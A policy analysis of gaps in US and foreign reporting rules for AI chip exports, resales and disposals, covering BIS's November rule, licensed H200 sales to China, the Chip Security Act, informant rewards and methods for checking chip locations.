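| Method (sale, donation, return, destruction) | No |
| Carrier's receipt or other supporting evidence | No |
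| Name of whoever paid | Only if the payer is a party to the transaction |

Knowing each buyer's ultimate parent would help officials spot hidden Chinese ownership. The lack of serial numbers is a serious weakness, because officials can use the reports to identify which companies bought a seized model, but not which of them owned the seized chips. Suppliers could add the numbers at little cost if they already record them at shipment.

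The reporting requirement also covers only certain sales. Suppose the Malaysian subsidiary of an American cloud company buys 800 H100s, and the supplier reports the sale. Three years later, the subsidiary sells 400 of them to a Malaysian company and 200 to another American-owned data center, returns 40 to Nvidia in the United States, and shreds 160 on site. It needs a license for the 400 and must report the 200. US customs would have an import record for the 40. But the rule doesn't require the subsidiary to tell BIS about the 40 or the 160, so an official working from BIS's own files would expect it to still have 200 chips.

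The exemption is based on the assumption that companies headquartered in the United States are safer recipients. This is probably true of large cloud companies but less obviously true of small traders, since ALX Solutions, Earthmade and Hao Global were all American companies. A smuggler who can no longer ship to a fictitious Malaysian customer without a license might instead open a Malaysian branch of his own firm and name it as the recipient. The monthly report would at least record each delivery under the firm's name, and a two-person company that received hundreds of servers should attract attention if someone reads the reports.

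### Data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies

The November rule also requires a supplier to get a license if it has "knowledge" that the hardware is going to a foreign data center that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to certain companies. These are companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or Country Group D:5. National Law Review converts the threshold into 758 H100s (95 eight-chip servers), 334 B200s or five of Nvidia's 72-chip racks.

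An operator cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a customer's computing among several buildings. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and workloads as one system. It also counts indirect access, so a data center can fall under the control if a Singapore company rents chips there and trains a model on them for a firm in Beijing.

BIS reads a 2023 rule as covering some smaller arrangements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes BIS's position that a chip can be "for" a restricted company if that company is the main remote user, with more than half of the data center's computing. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s. Renting 800 to a Beijing firm would exceed the new threshold of 12 million TPP, while renting 700 would fall below both limits. A site with 200 H100s cannot reach 12 million TPP on its own, but if it rented 150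 of them to the Beijing firm, BIS could say that the site's suppliers had needed a license all along.

If a data center crosses the threshold only after delivery, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer, and whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, must get a license. According to WilmerHale, an operator can be liable even if it had no part in importing the hardware, and data centers abroad run by American companies get no exception. The rule does not cover a data center in Virginia, because its chips have never left the United States.

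Data centers that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a license if they want to continue. The rule requires them to have the license by then, although A&O Shearman calls the period an application window. BIS controls how fast it decides on applications.

BIS does not automatically receive most of the information these provisions generate. A seller must obtain the data center's checks on its customers and keep a record of them. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) reports that when a sale needs no license, suppliers must also notify buyers that they will need one if they later provide restricted companies with computing above the threshold. BIS does not receive a copy of this notice. But the duty applies to resellers as well as the first exporter, so a chip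 that changes hands three times should produce three notices. An investigator could ask each holder for the notice it received and the one it passed on.

The only regular filing to BIS concerns an exclusion for "commercial recommender systems", tools that rank products or posts for shoppers and social media users. A supplier can provide chips for such a system without a license, however much computing is involved, if it submits certain information to BIS. A&O Shearman notes that the exclusion does not cover systems that generate text, images, audio, video or software. Since the same chip can run either kind of program, BIS would have to verify the use described in the filing by other means.

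### Industry's objections and BIS's reasons

BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, so most of the detailed criticism so far comes from law firms that advise chip companies and data centers. WilmerHale doubts that BIS's legal authority covers the whole rule. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorizes BIS to regulate exports, reexports and transfers of items, but renting out a computer is a service. BIS had itself supported a bill, not yet law, that would give it power over remote access.

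The claim about past conduct is the most disputed. BIS says that companies that violated the 2023 rule, as it reads the rule, should submit a "voluntary self-disclosure", a report of their own violations that usually reduces the penalty. But Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) dates BIS's earlier, contrary advice to 2009 and 2014. National Law Review mocks the idea that the ban had existed since 2023 without anybody noticing. BIS can base an argument on the broad words "for an entity" in the 2023 rule, but a company that relied on two published opinions seems to have a stronger argument.

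Other objections are practical. The threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP that the abandoned Diffusion Rule would have let each customer buy in a year without a license. The threshold covers computing that restricted companies can use, while the Diffusion Rule's limit covered a year's purchases, but WilmerHale expects the new threshold to affect more companies. Holland & Knight expects a significant new compliance burden throughout the supply chain, because a server builder now has to know who its customer's customers are and who owns or controls them. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds linked sites together.

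BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A company in Beijing that may not buy 1,000 H100s could train the same model by renting them in Johor, which would defeat much of the purpose of the existing controls. BIS wants ownership checks so that a restricted company can't escape the rule through a restructuring or spinoff. Its press release describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. WilmerHale takes this wording as a sign of disagreement within the government about whether to issue the rule.

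BIS's policy argument is strong even where its legal argument is doubtful. The legal doubt matters less for physical diversion, because the Act plainly covers a foreign company's resale of a controlled server. The monthly reports and the license requirement for the five countries have a stronger legal basis than the limits on remote access, so they could survive even if a court struck down those limits.

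### The former program for approved data centers

BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the Data Center Validated End User program in 2024. The program lasted about two years and came closer to the stock balance than anything in the new rule. Once BIS had reviewed and approved a foreign data center, its suppliers could ship it AI chips without a separate license for every order. In return, the data center had to keep an inventory log of the chips it received and report to BIS every six months.

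A license shows only how many chips BIS allowed a company to receive. Two reports six months apart would have let BIS account for changes in the owner's stock of chips, though BIS would have been relying on the owner's own figures.

The November rule abolished the program along with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, although National Law Review notes that the general Validated End User program remains. BIS can still impose reporting conditions on an individual license, but it no longer has a standard scheme requiring approved foreign data centers to keep and submit a running account of their chips. The new monthly reports record deliveries to American-owned companies, and license applications record proposed deliveries to others, but neither shows how many chips a site holds a year later.

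Losing the program matters less than it might seem, because it was voluntary. A company planning to divert chips had no reason to apply for a program that required a background review and regular reports. The program's main uses were to rule out honest data centers, so that officials could concentrate on the rest, and to give BIS a tested set of requirements that it could have made compulsory for others.

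BIS still approves some buyers in advance. According to Holland & Knight, chips going to the United Arab Emirates need a license unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

### Licensed chips in China

In January 2026, BIS introduced case-by-case licensing for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, which includes the H200. The US government has reportedly approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies. If all of them were delivered, they would total more than six times CNAS's central estimate of the number of chips smuggled in 2024. An investigator who finds a chip in China now has to check whether a license covers it.

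Some cases are easy to judge under the policy published in the Federal Register. A B200 has a TPP of about 36,000 and a B300 about 54,000, so neither qualifies, and BIS will still presumptively refuse to license them. The 130 servers in the Taiwanese case contained B300s, so they could not have been exported under this policy. The policy also covers only exports from the United States. If a Malaysian company wants to send an H200 to Shenzhen, BIS will presumptively refuse, even though it might license the same model for export from California. A chip found in China whose last recorded owner was in Malaysia is therefore suspect, even if the model is eligible. BIS will also presumptively refuse sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary outside China.

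The hard cases are H200s and weaker chips that could have come directly from the United States. The exporter must give the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) nine certifications about them. It must state how many units of the product it has shipped to American customers, and show that the total computing power sent to China will not exceed 50 percent of what American customers have received. It must also describe the buyer's physical security and its checks on customers, and list remote users from China and seven other countries. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment before the shipment leaves.

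These certifications do not require the exporter to give BIS the serial numbers. The laboratory confirms that the product is as powerful as the exporter claims, but it does not have to identify each chip. BIS could require the numbers as a condition of a license, and the manufacturer can presumably work out which ones it shipped. Without them, a company can easily pass off smuggled chips as licensed ones. Suppose a company in Shenzhen has a license for 5,000 H200s, receives them all, and buys 500 more from a smuggler. An inspector who sees 5,000 chips in one building and is told of the license would find nothing wrong, and the other 500 could be in another building with a copy of the same paperwork.

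BIS expected the policy to bring about 100 additional license applications a year. If those applications covered nearly 900,000 chips, each would cover about 9,000 on average. The actual number of licenses may be quite different, but a license that covers thousands of chips is, on its own, a poor way to identify a single chip.

The certifications also do not require the buyer to report that it has sold, returned or scrapped the hardware, although they cover in detail who may use the chips remotely and restrict where the buyer may send models trained on them. A Chinese company that resells a licensed H200 to another user in China is making an in-country transfer, and BIS reviews license applications for such transfers with a presumption of denial. But without a duty to report resales, a chip that BIS correctly licensed to an online retailer in 2026 could be in a military laboratory in 2028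 while the license file still listed the retailer.

### Foreign governments

The November rule pressures the foreign governments whose help American officials need. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that it may respond with import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status for those countries in its export control system.

Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but its prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said on 17 November that it would help American officials make checks there. He also promised action against companies that break Singapore's laws or use the country to get around foreign controls. Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports his claim that the government tracks the chips used in the country and knows "exactly how they are deployed" in its data centers.

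That tracking would cover only a small part of the trade. In 2025 Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips were in use there. According to Wong, most of the chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country, because the sellers ship them straight to other destinations. A company in Singapore can buy a server and have it delivered to Malaysia without the server appearing in Singapore's records of local use. A count of sales by billing address therefore shows little about where chips are, so the monthly American report needs to include both the parties and the ultimate destination.

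Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Comparing the two figures can help show whether the imported chips are being used there. A data center that imported 500 eight-chip servers, at about 10 kilowatts each, should draw up to 5 megawatts when they are all busy. If it never draws more than 1 megawatt, most of the servers are idle, in storage or somewhere else.

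Unless the Malaysian form also covers disposals, officials could not use it to tell lawful sales from smuggling. Other records should already show some of the chips leaving the country, because Malaysia's trade ministry announced in July 2025 that companies would have to get a permit and give 30 days' notice to export or transship American AI chips. A sale from one Malaysian data center to another would not require that permit.

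Like the United States, the EU requires exporters of controlled goods to keep detailed records, and its 2021 dual-use regulation sets a minimum of five years. Most such goods can move between member states without a license, so an owner in Germany could generally sell a server to a company in Poland without telling an export authority. Taiwan requires export permits for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, and exporters must declare the end user. Neither the EU nor Taiwan appears to require owners to routinely report the resale or scrapping of AI chips.

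### Which transactions leave a record

The table applies the four American duties to an H100 server, or to H200s where specified. In every row, nobody has reason to suspect diversion, and the recipient has no restricted parent unless noted. "Gap" means that the duty does not require anyone to record or report the transaction.

| Transaction | License | Shipment data | Records | Report to BIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
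| Export from the United States to an American-owned data center in Malaysia | Not needed if the supplier reports | Yes | Yes | Yes, monthly |
| Export from the United States to a Malaysian-owned company in Malaysia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Gap, apart from the license application |
| Resale within Malaysia to an American-owned company | Not needed if the seller reports | Gap | Yes | Yes, monthly |
| Resale within Malaysia to a Malaysian-owned company | Yes | Gap | Yes | Gap, apart from the license application |
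| Reexport from Singapore to a Japanese company in Japan | No | Gap | Yes | Gap |
| Sale between two companies inside the United States | No | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Return from Malaysia to the maker in the United States | No | US import record only | Customs records only | Gap |
| Destruction on the owner's premises, in the United States or abroad | No | Gap | Gap | Gap |
| Licensed export of H200s from the United States to China | Yes | Yes | Yes | Certifications and test results before export, without serial numbers |
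| Resale of those H200s within China | Yes, presumptively refused | Gap | Yes, but hard to enforce | Gap |
| Foreign data center begins renting more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes | None, as no hardware moves | Yes | Gap, apart from the license application |

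## Proposals for wider reporting and a chip registry

The broadest proposal for closing these gaps is a chip registry, a database that links each chip's identifier to its current owner and location and that owners update at every transfer. The idea dates from at least 2023. Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, writing for CNAS, wanted a registry to catch smugglers. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit instead wanted to help governments verify limits on the training of large AI models, which meant monitoring the chip supply chain so that nobody could build up a large stock of untracked chips. In 2024, Sastry and colleagues listed an international registry among four ways for governments to see who is developing advanced AI. The co-authors disagreed about which of these ideas were desirable and warned that small design details could decide whether such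 a policy did more good than harm.

Later proposals would require less. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) includes a draft rule that would require owners to notify BIS of large transfers involving a foreign place or company. The rule is designed so that BIS could adopt it with its existing powers and budget. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some means of checking that exported chips have not been diverted. The bill's reporting duty differs between a July 2025 draft (US House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) and the text proposed in June 2026 (Huizenga, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay informants.

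| Proposal | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Penalty or reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Whoever gives up the chip | Every transfer | At or soon after the transfer | A national or international registry | Depends on the law that creates it |
| Notification rule (2025) | The owner before the transfer | More than 100 items in three months, with a foreign place or party involved | End of the following month | BIS | EAR penalties and possible Entity Listing |
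| Chip Security Act, July 2025 draft | Holders of an export license or other authorization | Credible information about a wrong location, a wrong user or tampering | "Promptly" | The head of BIS | None stated |
| Chip Security Act, June 2026 text | Left to Commerce's rule | A failed check on whether a chip has been diverted | After a reasonable time to investigate or make repairs | BIS | Same as for other export violations |
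| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Informants, voluntarily | Original information about an export violation | None | BIS | 10 to 30 percent of the fines collected |

### The notification rule

Grunewald and Fist drafted a reporting rule for BIS to add to its regulations, modeled on an existing one for thermal cameras. Their rule would cover any change of location or ownership that involves a foreign place or party. BIS would therefore learn of a large reexport from Singapore to Japan, which nobody has to report today.

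The terms "change of ownership" and "change of location" are broad. The first includes gifts, transfers between affiliates and some takeovers, so the rule could cover the sale of a Singapore subsidiary that owns 2,000 chips. The second includes a move between two buildings of the same company. If Megaspeed moved chips from a data center to a warehouse, it would have had to give BIS the new address, as would its suppliers if they delivered the chips straight to the warehouse. BIS would then have known where to look for the 50,000 chips that Nvidia could not find, or would have had a false statement to investigate.

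The draft rule excludes loans and leases. It also doesn't cover chips destroyed on the owner's premises, because their address and owner don't change, so a company in Johor could claim to have shredded 500 chips without telling BIS. It doesn't cover sales within the United States either, including the North Carolina supplier's sale to Hao Global.

According to the proposal's summary, companies would report within a month, but the draft text allows longer. If an owner transfers chips on 3 March, the report is due on 30 April, 58 days later. The monthly report that BIS introduced in November 2026 for certain American-owned buyers would be due on 1 April. BIS has therefore already set a shorter deadline, though for a narrower group of sales.

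The spreadsheet that owners would send to BIS is also the closest of these proposals to a disclosure form that a data center or AI developer could fill in. For each item, it asks for:

- the serial number, defined as "the most tamper-resistant unique identifier present and inspectable on the device"
- the product name and export classification
- whether the owner has declared the item lost
- the expected start and end dates of the transfer
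- contact details for the new owner and for whoever owns or runs the site where the item is going

The owner must attach a purchase order if one exists. Defining the serial number this way makes it harder to cheat by moving a printed label between servers. Asking separately about the new owner and the site is useful because many companies keep their servers in somebody else's building.

The form has no fields for the method of transfer, the recipient's ultimate parent or the payer. It also covers one transfer at a time, so a company reporting for the first time would not have to list what it sold or scrapped in earlier years. A questionnaire for data centers would need a question about those earlier sales and disposals, including the recipients.

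### The Chip Security Act

The Act's main requirement is that exported AI chips have a "chip security mechanism". This can be a technical check on the chip's location, a regular inventory at the site, or a written assurance from a trusted owner.

The July 2025 draft would have required license holders to report any credible information they obtained about diversion or tampering. It would not have required them to seek out such information, so it gave sellers no new reason to look. The draft also defined a wrong location as one that differed from the location in the license application. Greg Lui's alleged sales needed no license on paper, so BIS would have had no application to check against.

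Huizenga's June 2026 text ties reporting to a failed check, which is a better trigger because it does not depend on whether a seller looks for signs of diversion. If the mechanism cannot confirm that a chip has not been diverted, the company has time to investigate or repair it before telling BIS. However, Commerce's final rule "may include" this duty under the text, so Commerce could leave it out.

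The 2026 text made the reporting duty optional but expanded Commerce's power to build a registry. Both versions allow Commerce to keep a record of covered chips, with the location and current end user of each. The 2025 draft let it demand the necessary information only from holders of licenses or other authorizations. The 2026 text extends this to anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding, distributing or exporting the chips. A record on this scale would effectively be a chip registry, though it would omit chips inside the United States, which the text exempts. Commerce would also need to keep old entries, because if it overwrote them at each transfer, an investigator who found a chip in Shenzhen could not see who had held it before.

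The 2026 text would let an American company periodically attest that all its chips are accounted for, provided it certifies that it keeps secure control over their operation, repair and disposal. The 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation. A company could hardly sign such a statement honestly without a record of the chips it had sold and scrapped, but Commerce would not necessarily receive that record.

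The bill is now close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval on 26 March (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026), after a vote of 42 to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters then sought to attach the bill to the National Defense Authorization Act, the defense bill that Congress has passed every year for half a century. By November the Senate's version included the Chip Security Act, although the Trump administration had not endorsed it (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). According to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026), a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's reported relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, strengthened the push for tighter controls.

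On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to put the Act in the final defense bill, Eastland reported the next day in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. At that point congressional leaders had not released the final text and neither chamber had voted on it. Eastland's sources said the chip measures had changed little. If the June timetable is unchanged and the president signs the bill in late December, Commerce will have until late December 2027 to issue its final rule, so any new reports are unlikely to begin much before 2028.

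Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, wants to go further than the bill. He told MIT Technology Review that he will propose licenses for operating advanced GPUs, which would have to be verified before a chip could connect. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the interview.

### Rewards for informants

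The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act relies on tips from people who know about a violation but would otherwise have little reason to report it. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes the version the Senate passed in May 2026. BIS would have to open a secure channel for tips within 120 days of the bill becoming law, and start a formal investigation within 60 days if it found a tip credible. The bill would also forbid employers from firing or harassing workers who lawfully report violations.

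The model is a program at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Grunewald and Fist report that the SEC has paid more than $2.2 billion to 444 informants, an average of about $5 million each. They estimate that several of the smuggling cases reported in 2024 could each have led to a penalty of more than $200 million. At the bill's rates, an informant would receive between $20 million and $60 million from a $200 million penalty.

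This approach seems well suited to large smuggling schemes because they need many helpers. Anyone who moved or labeled the dummy servers in the Super Micro case might have known enough to alert BIS. Disposal reports would make such tips easier to check, since a worker could point to a specific entry and say that the servers listed there never went to the named buyer.

The weakness is that the reward comes out of fines BIS actually collects, so an employee of a shell company with an empty bank account might get nothing, while an employee of a large server builder could expect a payment. Most chip smuggling probably happens outside the United States, so Grunewald and Fist would make foreigners eligible, as the SEC does. They note that the SEC has received tips from at least 130 countries. They would also let private individuals sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.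 In fiscal year 2022, such lawsuits brought in about 90 percent of the $2.2 billion the government recovered under an existing law against defrauding it.

The House does not appear to have voted on the bill, which is not among the three chip measures cleared for the defense package. If the House has not passed the bill by the time a new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce it.

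### Locating chips for an international agreement

An international agreement might limit how much computing power anyone may use to train an AI model. Inspectors could verify the limit at data centers they knew about, but a government or company could evade it by training the model elsewhere. Inspectors would therefore first have to find out where the world's existing chips are.

Inspectors could begin with the manufacturers' sales records. Suppose, using invented figures, that these show sales of 10 million H100-equivalents. Governments declare 9.4 million, and there is good evidence that owners destroyed another 300,000. That leaves 300,000 unaccounted for. Some may be broken or in storage, but inspectors could not rule out a secret data center until they had found most of them.

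Even a third of that number, 100,000 H100s, could perform about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days at 40 percent of their peak speed, the rate Grunewald and Fist assume for training. That is about 30 times the 10²⁵ training operations above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. 100,000 is also the low end of Scher and colleagues' estimate of how many H100s smugglers have already moved into China.

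This is why their draft treaty starts with old sales records. A treaty binds governments, so they would have to report to the international body, and each would need a domestic law requiring its companies to hand over the figures. A government without such a law would have to begin by asking companies about sales from years earlier. By then some of the buyers would have closed and some of the records would be gone. Governments therefore have a reason to collect disposal reports even if they doubt they will ever sign a treaty, because nobody can easily reconstruct the information later.

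Records built for export control would cover only part of what a treaty needs. Neither the notification rule nor the Chip Security Act covers chips that stay in the United States, but other countries would be unlikely to accept limits on their own computing unless American chips were counted too. China would also have to declare chips that reached it illegally, which it has little reason to do if a declaration helps American prosecutors. Negotiators might have to promise not to use declarations in smuggling cases. Officials who have spent years pursuing those cases would find this hard to accept, but without the promise, the smuggled chips, which most need counting, would probably stay off the register.

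### Size thresholds and older chips

The notification rule's threshold of 100 "items" is ambiguous because an item could be a server or a whole rack. The rule applies to hardware classified as 4A090, the EAR category for computers and other products that contain controlled AI chips. Bare chips have a separate classification, 3A090, which the draft does not mention. If one server is one item, an owner could transfer 100 eight-chip servers, or 800 chips, in three months without telling BIS. If one 72-chip rack is one item, the figure would be 7,200 chips.

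| Transfer | Servers | Chips | Over 100 if the rule counts servers? | Over 100 if it counts chips? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dell servers found in Shanghai | 22 | 176 | No | Yes |
| One of Lui's alleged orders | 27 | 216 | No | Yes |
| First part of the Taiwanese shipment | 74 | 592 | No | Yes |
| Whole Taiwanese order | 130 | 1,040 | Yes | Yes |

The three-month total would make it harder for an owner to avoid reporting by splitting a sale into small lots. Lui's company might have crossed the threshold anyway once its other orders were counted. Counting total processing performance (TPP) would be better still, because it measures racks and loose chips on the same scale. A threshold equal to 100 H100s would be about 1.58 million TPP. It would take 318 A100s to exceed that, but only one 72-chip rack.

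Even this threshold may be too high. Grunewald and Fist estimate from press reports that the average seller of smuggled chips in China sells about 200 chips a year. A shell company supplying one such seller would move about 50 chips a quarter and never have to file a report. Their search and the reporting they drew on suggest there are around 70 sellers, who together would sell 14,000 chips a year at this average rate. They suspect that some sellers handle far more, and those would be easier to catch.

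Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing from such schemes to protect privacy. That is sensible for a student with a graphics card, but a company that buys two eight-chip servers has spent over half a million dollars and can reasonably be expected to fill in a form. The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would still exempt nearly all individuals.

A lower threshold means more reports. Suppose 1 million chips leave the United States each year in 125,000 eight-chip servers, and each server changes hands twice more abroad. That makes 375,000 server transfers, counting the export. BIS would receive 3,750 reports a year if the servers move in lots of 100, and 37,500 if they move in lots of ten. A computer can match serial numbers at either scale, but officials would have to follow up far more mistakes and late reports at the higher volume.

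Reporting every transfer makes the most sense for traders, who may hold hardware for only a few weeks. A data center that keeps its chips for years could file an inventory every quarter and report any transfers when they occur. Huizenga's text would allow this difference because it lets Commerce vary its requirements by region and party.

Neither the notification rule nor the Act sets an age limit for chips, but under the notification rule a chip already abroad would enter BIS's records only when it next changed location or owner. A GPU bought in 2023 and kept in place for six years would not appear until 2029. A one-time declaration by existing owners would record such chips much sooner. The 2026 text would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of chips exported in the past, but the power it gives Commerce to demand information seems to apply only to chips now being exported or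 transferred.

Reporting should stop once a chip is no longer worth controlling. Sastry and colleagues suggest periodically reviewing which hardware the controls cover. Resale value would help guide such a review, because a chip that restricted buyers still pay thousands of dollars for is evidently still useful to them.

### Trade secrets and the security of data centers

A full set of transfer reports would show who buys from whom, in what quantities and when. A server builder could use this information to approach a competitor's best customers, and an investor could estimate Nvidia's sales before the company published them. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of strategic and commercial information among the main risks of governing computing power. A report may also reveal a buyer's plans for a new AI product months before launch.

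These are good reasons to keep individual reports confidential, but not to withhold them from BIS, which already handles similar details in license applications. Huizenga's text would extend the confidentiality provisions of existing export control law to the new program. It would also require Commerce to explain how the rules would apply in countries whose laws restrict data sharing. Without a workable answer, a Malaysian company might be unable to comply with American law without breaking Malaysian law.

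The security objection is stronger, because a list with the address of every large stock of AI chips would be valuable to a thief, a foreign intelligence service or a government planning an attack. The list would add little about the largest data centers, which are already difficult to hide, but it would reveal much more about warehouses, smaller sites and chips in transit, which have less protection.

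The notification rule would have owners email their spreadsheets to BIS. This would cost little to set up, but email is a poor way to collect such a list. BIS could reduce the damage from a leak by storing addresses separately from serial numbers and letting most staff see only a code for each site. Before an international agreement, governments could also exchange totals by country and reveal exact sites only to inspectors.

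Complete secrecy would also hinder outsiders, who have found some of the diversion. A public record of Aperia's disposals, for example, could have helped the reporters who traced the Dell servers to Shanghai. BIS could keep some of the benefit of a public record by publishing totals for each country and letting anyone check whether an owner has reported a particular serial number missing. The check would help honest buyers of used servers avoid stolen or diverted chips without revealing who owned the chips, though smugglers' customers would presumably not use it.

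### Cost, foreign rivals and foreign resellers

Small resellers may object that they have no compliance staff. Grunewald and Fist reply that large sellers already hold most of the information and can automate the reports, while small ones sell so little that they can fill in the form by hand. Their argument is convincing for new servers if the builder supplies a file of serial numbers that each seller passes on with the goods. It is less convincing for a refurbisher that has bought a mixed lot of 300 used chips and has to identify each one. A refurbisher that tests every chip could record its serial number at the same time, but a broker that resells unopened pallets would have to do extra work or demand a list from its supplier.

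The notification rule would also cost BIS money, and the claim that it needs no larger budget is doubtful. Grunewald and Fist report that BIS had six export control officers for all of East, South and Southeast Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly only two in-house Mandarin speakers. When they wrote, BIS spent about $55 million a year on enforcement, while they estimated smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases at $140 million. BIS might be able to collect the spreadsheets with this budget, but it would need more people to follow up the suspicious ones. Grunewald and Fist separately recommend raising BIS's total budget from $191 million to $313 million.

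The chip industry's main complaint has been about technical tracking. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America, Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do the tracking, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about this. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to use software that can track the chips. That announcement weakens the industry's objection, which was never a strong argument against paper reports because companies have always had to record what they sell.

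Buyers might still turn to Chinese or other foreign chips to avoid American paperwork. Huizenga's text requires Commerce to assess foreign competition every year and lets it waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage. Under the text, Commerce would also consider whether better safeguards would allow easier exports to some countries, which could make reporting attractive to honest buyers. A notification takes far less time than a license application, and buyers in Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries generally need a license already. A company seems unlikely to give up a $400,000 server because the seller had to file a form, though a buyer worried about American surveillance might.

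Grunewald and Fist also respond to the fear of lost sales, in their case from stricter checks on customers. They argue that Nvidia could sell the same chips at home because American demand is so strong. That holds while chips are scarce, but losing foreign customers would hurt companies much more if supply caught up with demand.

The most serious objection is that foreign resellers can ignore a US reporting requirement if they expect no consequences. Grunewald and Fist answer that failing to report would violate the EAR, and that BIS could put the company on the Entity List and advise Nvidia and others to stop supplying it. An established distributor would then lose most of its business. The threat is weaker against a shell company set up for one large order, because it doesn't depend on future sales and its owners can register another company.

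Sellers can also take voluntary steps to prevent diversion. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs New AI Chip Notification Requirement, Whistleblower Program, Researchers Say* summarizes those that Grunewald and Fist recommend to chip companies, such as contracts that forbid resale and regular audits of distributors' sales data. A builder could also limit a new customer to a small first order and release the next only after the customer had accounted for the first. This would slow down legitimate startups, but it would have hindered the buyer in the Super Micro case, which kept placing orders for two years and would have had to explain where the previous servers had gone each time.

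## Checking reports against the chips themselves

An owner that reports selling 50 servers is claiming that the servers left, that the named buyer received them, and that the rest of its stock is still in place. Officials can check the first two claims against shipping papers and the buyer's records. To check the third, they have to inspect the chips or get an electronic reply from them.

Avellar and Grunewald compare methods that they think BIS, exporters or private auditors could start using within about a year. The table gives their ratings of intrusiveness and effectiveness for the methods relevant to a disposal report. They did not rate cost, so the cost column summarizes their comments.

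| Method | What the checker does | Cost | Intrusiveness | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Follows a sample of chips through contracts, shipping papers and receipts | Software could do much of the reading | Not invasive | Low |
| Customer check | Looks for restricted owners and managers behind a buyer | Resource-intensive unless automated | Not invasive | Medium |
| On-site inspection | Visits the site, counts chips and reads serial numbers | High, mainly in staff time | Invasive | High |
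| Remote video | Watches the site through fixed cameras | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Medium |
| Video walkthrough | Directs staff who carry a camera around the site | Lower than a visit | Relatively invasive | Medium |
| Return request | Tells the owner to send in a named chip within a day or two | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff to receive chips | Relatively invasive | High |
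| Delay check | Times a chip's reply to a server in a known place | Under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for servers | Not invasive | High |

The paper's ratings are based on judgment, not tests. "High" means hard to evade for state-linked buyers, companies that hide behind fronts, and brokers set up to smuggle. By that standard, two of the "high" ratings look generous. On-site inspection is rated high even though the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly staged a site with dummy servers. The delay check is also rated high, but it cannot detect the diversion of a chip before installation, which is when most of the alleged diversions took place.

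### Following the papers

Document tracing starts with a few chips chosen at random. The checker first compares the license, export filing, invoice, purchase order and the buyer's statement of use, which should all give the same parties, quantities and destination. The checker then uses the carrier's tracking data, the waybill (the carrier's document describing the shipment) and the receiving warehouse's log to find out whether the goods moved as declared.

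In the earlier example of a sale to a Malaysian reseller, the seller reported that 50 servers left for Johor on 9 March. The carrier should have a record of a pickup on that date, and the warehouse should have logged 50 boxes a few days later. The weight should match too. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so 50 of them should weigh more than 5,000 kilograms, and a waybill showing 500 would need explaining.

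Avellar and Grunewald would mostly use this method on direct sales by American companies and their subsidiaries, but much of the smuggling seems to happen well after those sales. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that on 3 December Nvidia's chief executive blamed diversion on sales by "our customers' customers' customer". Disposal reports from resellers would help trace chips further, but each new report would come from a company that American officials find harder to question.

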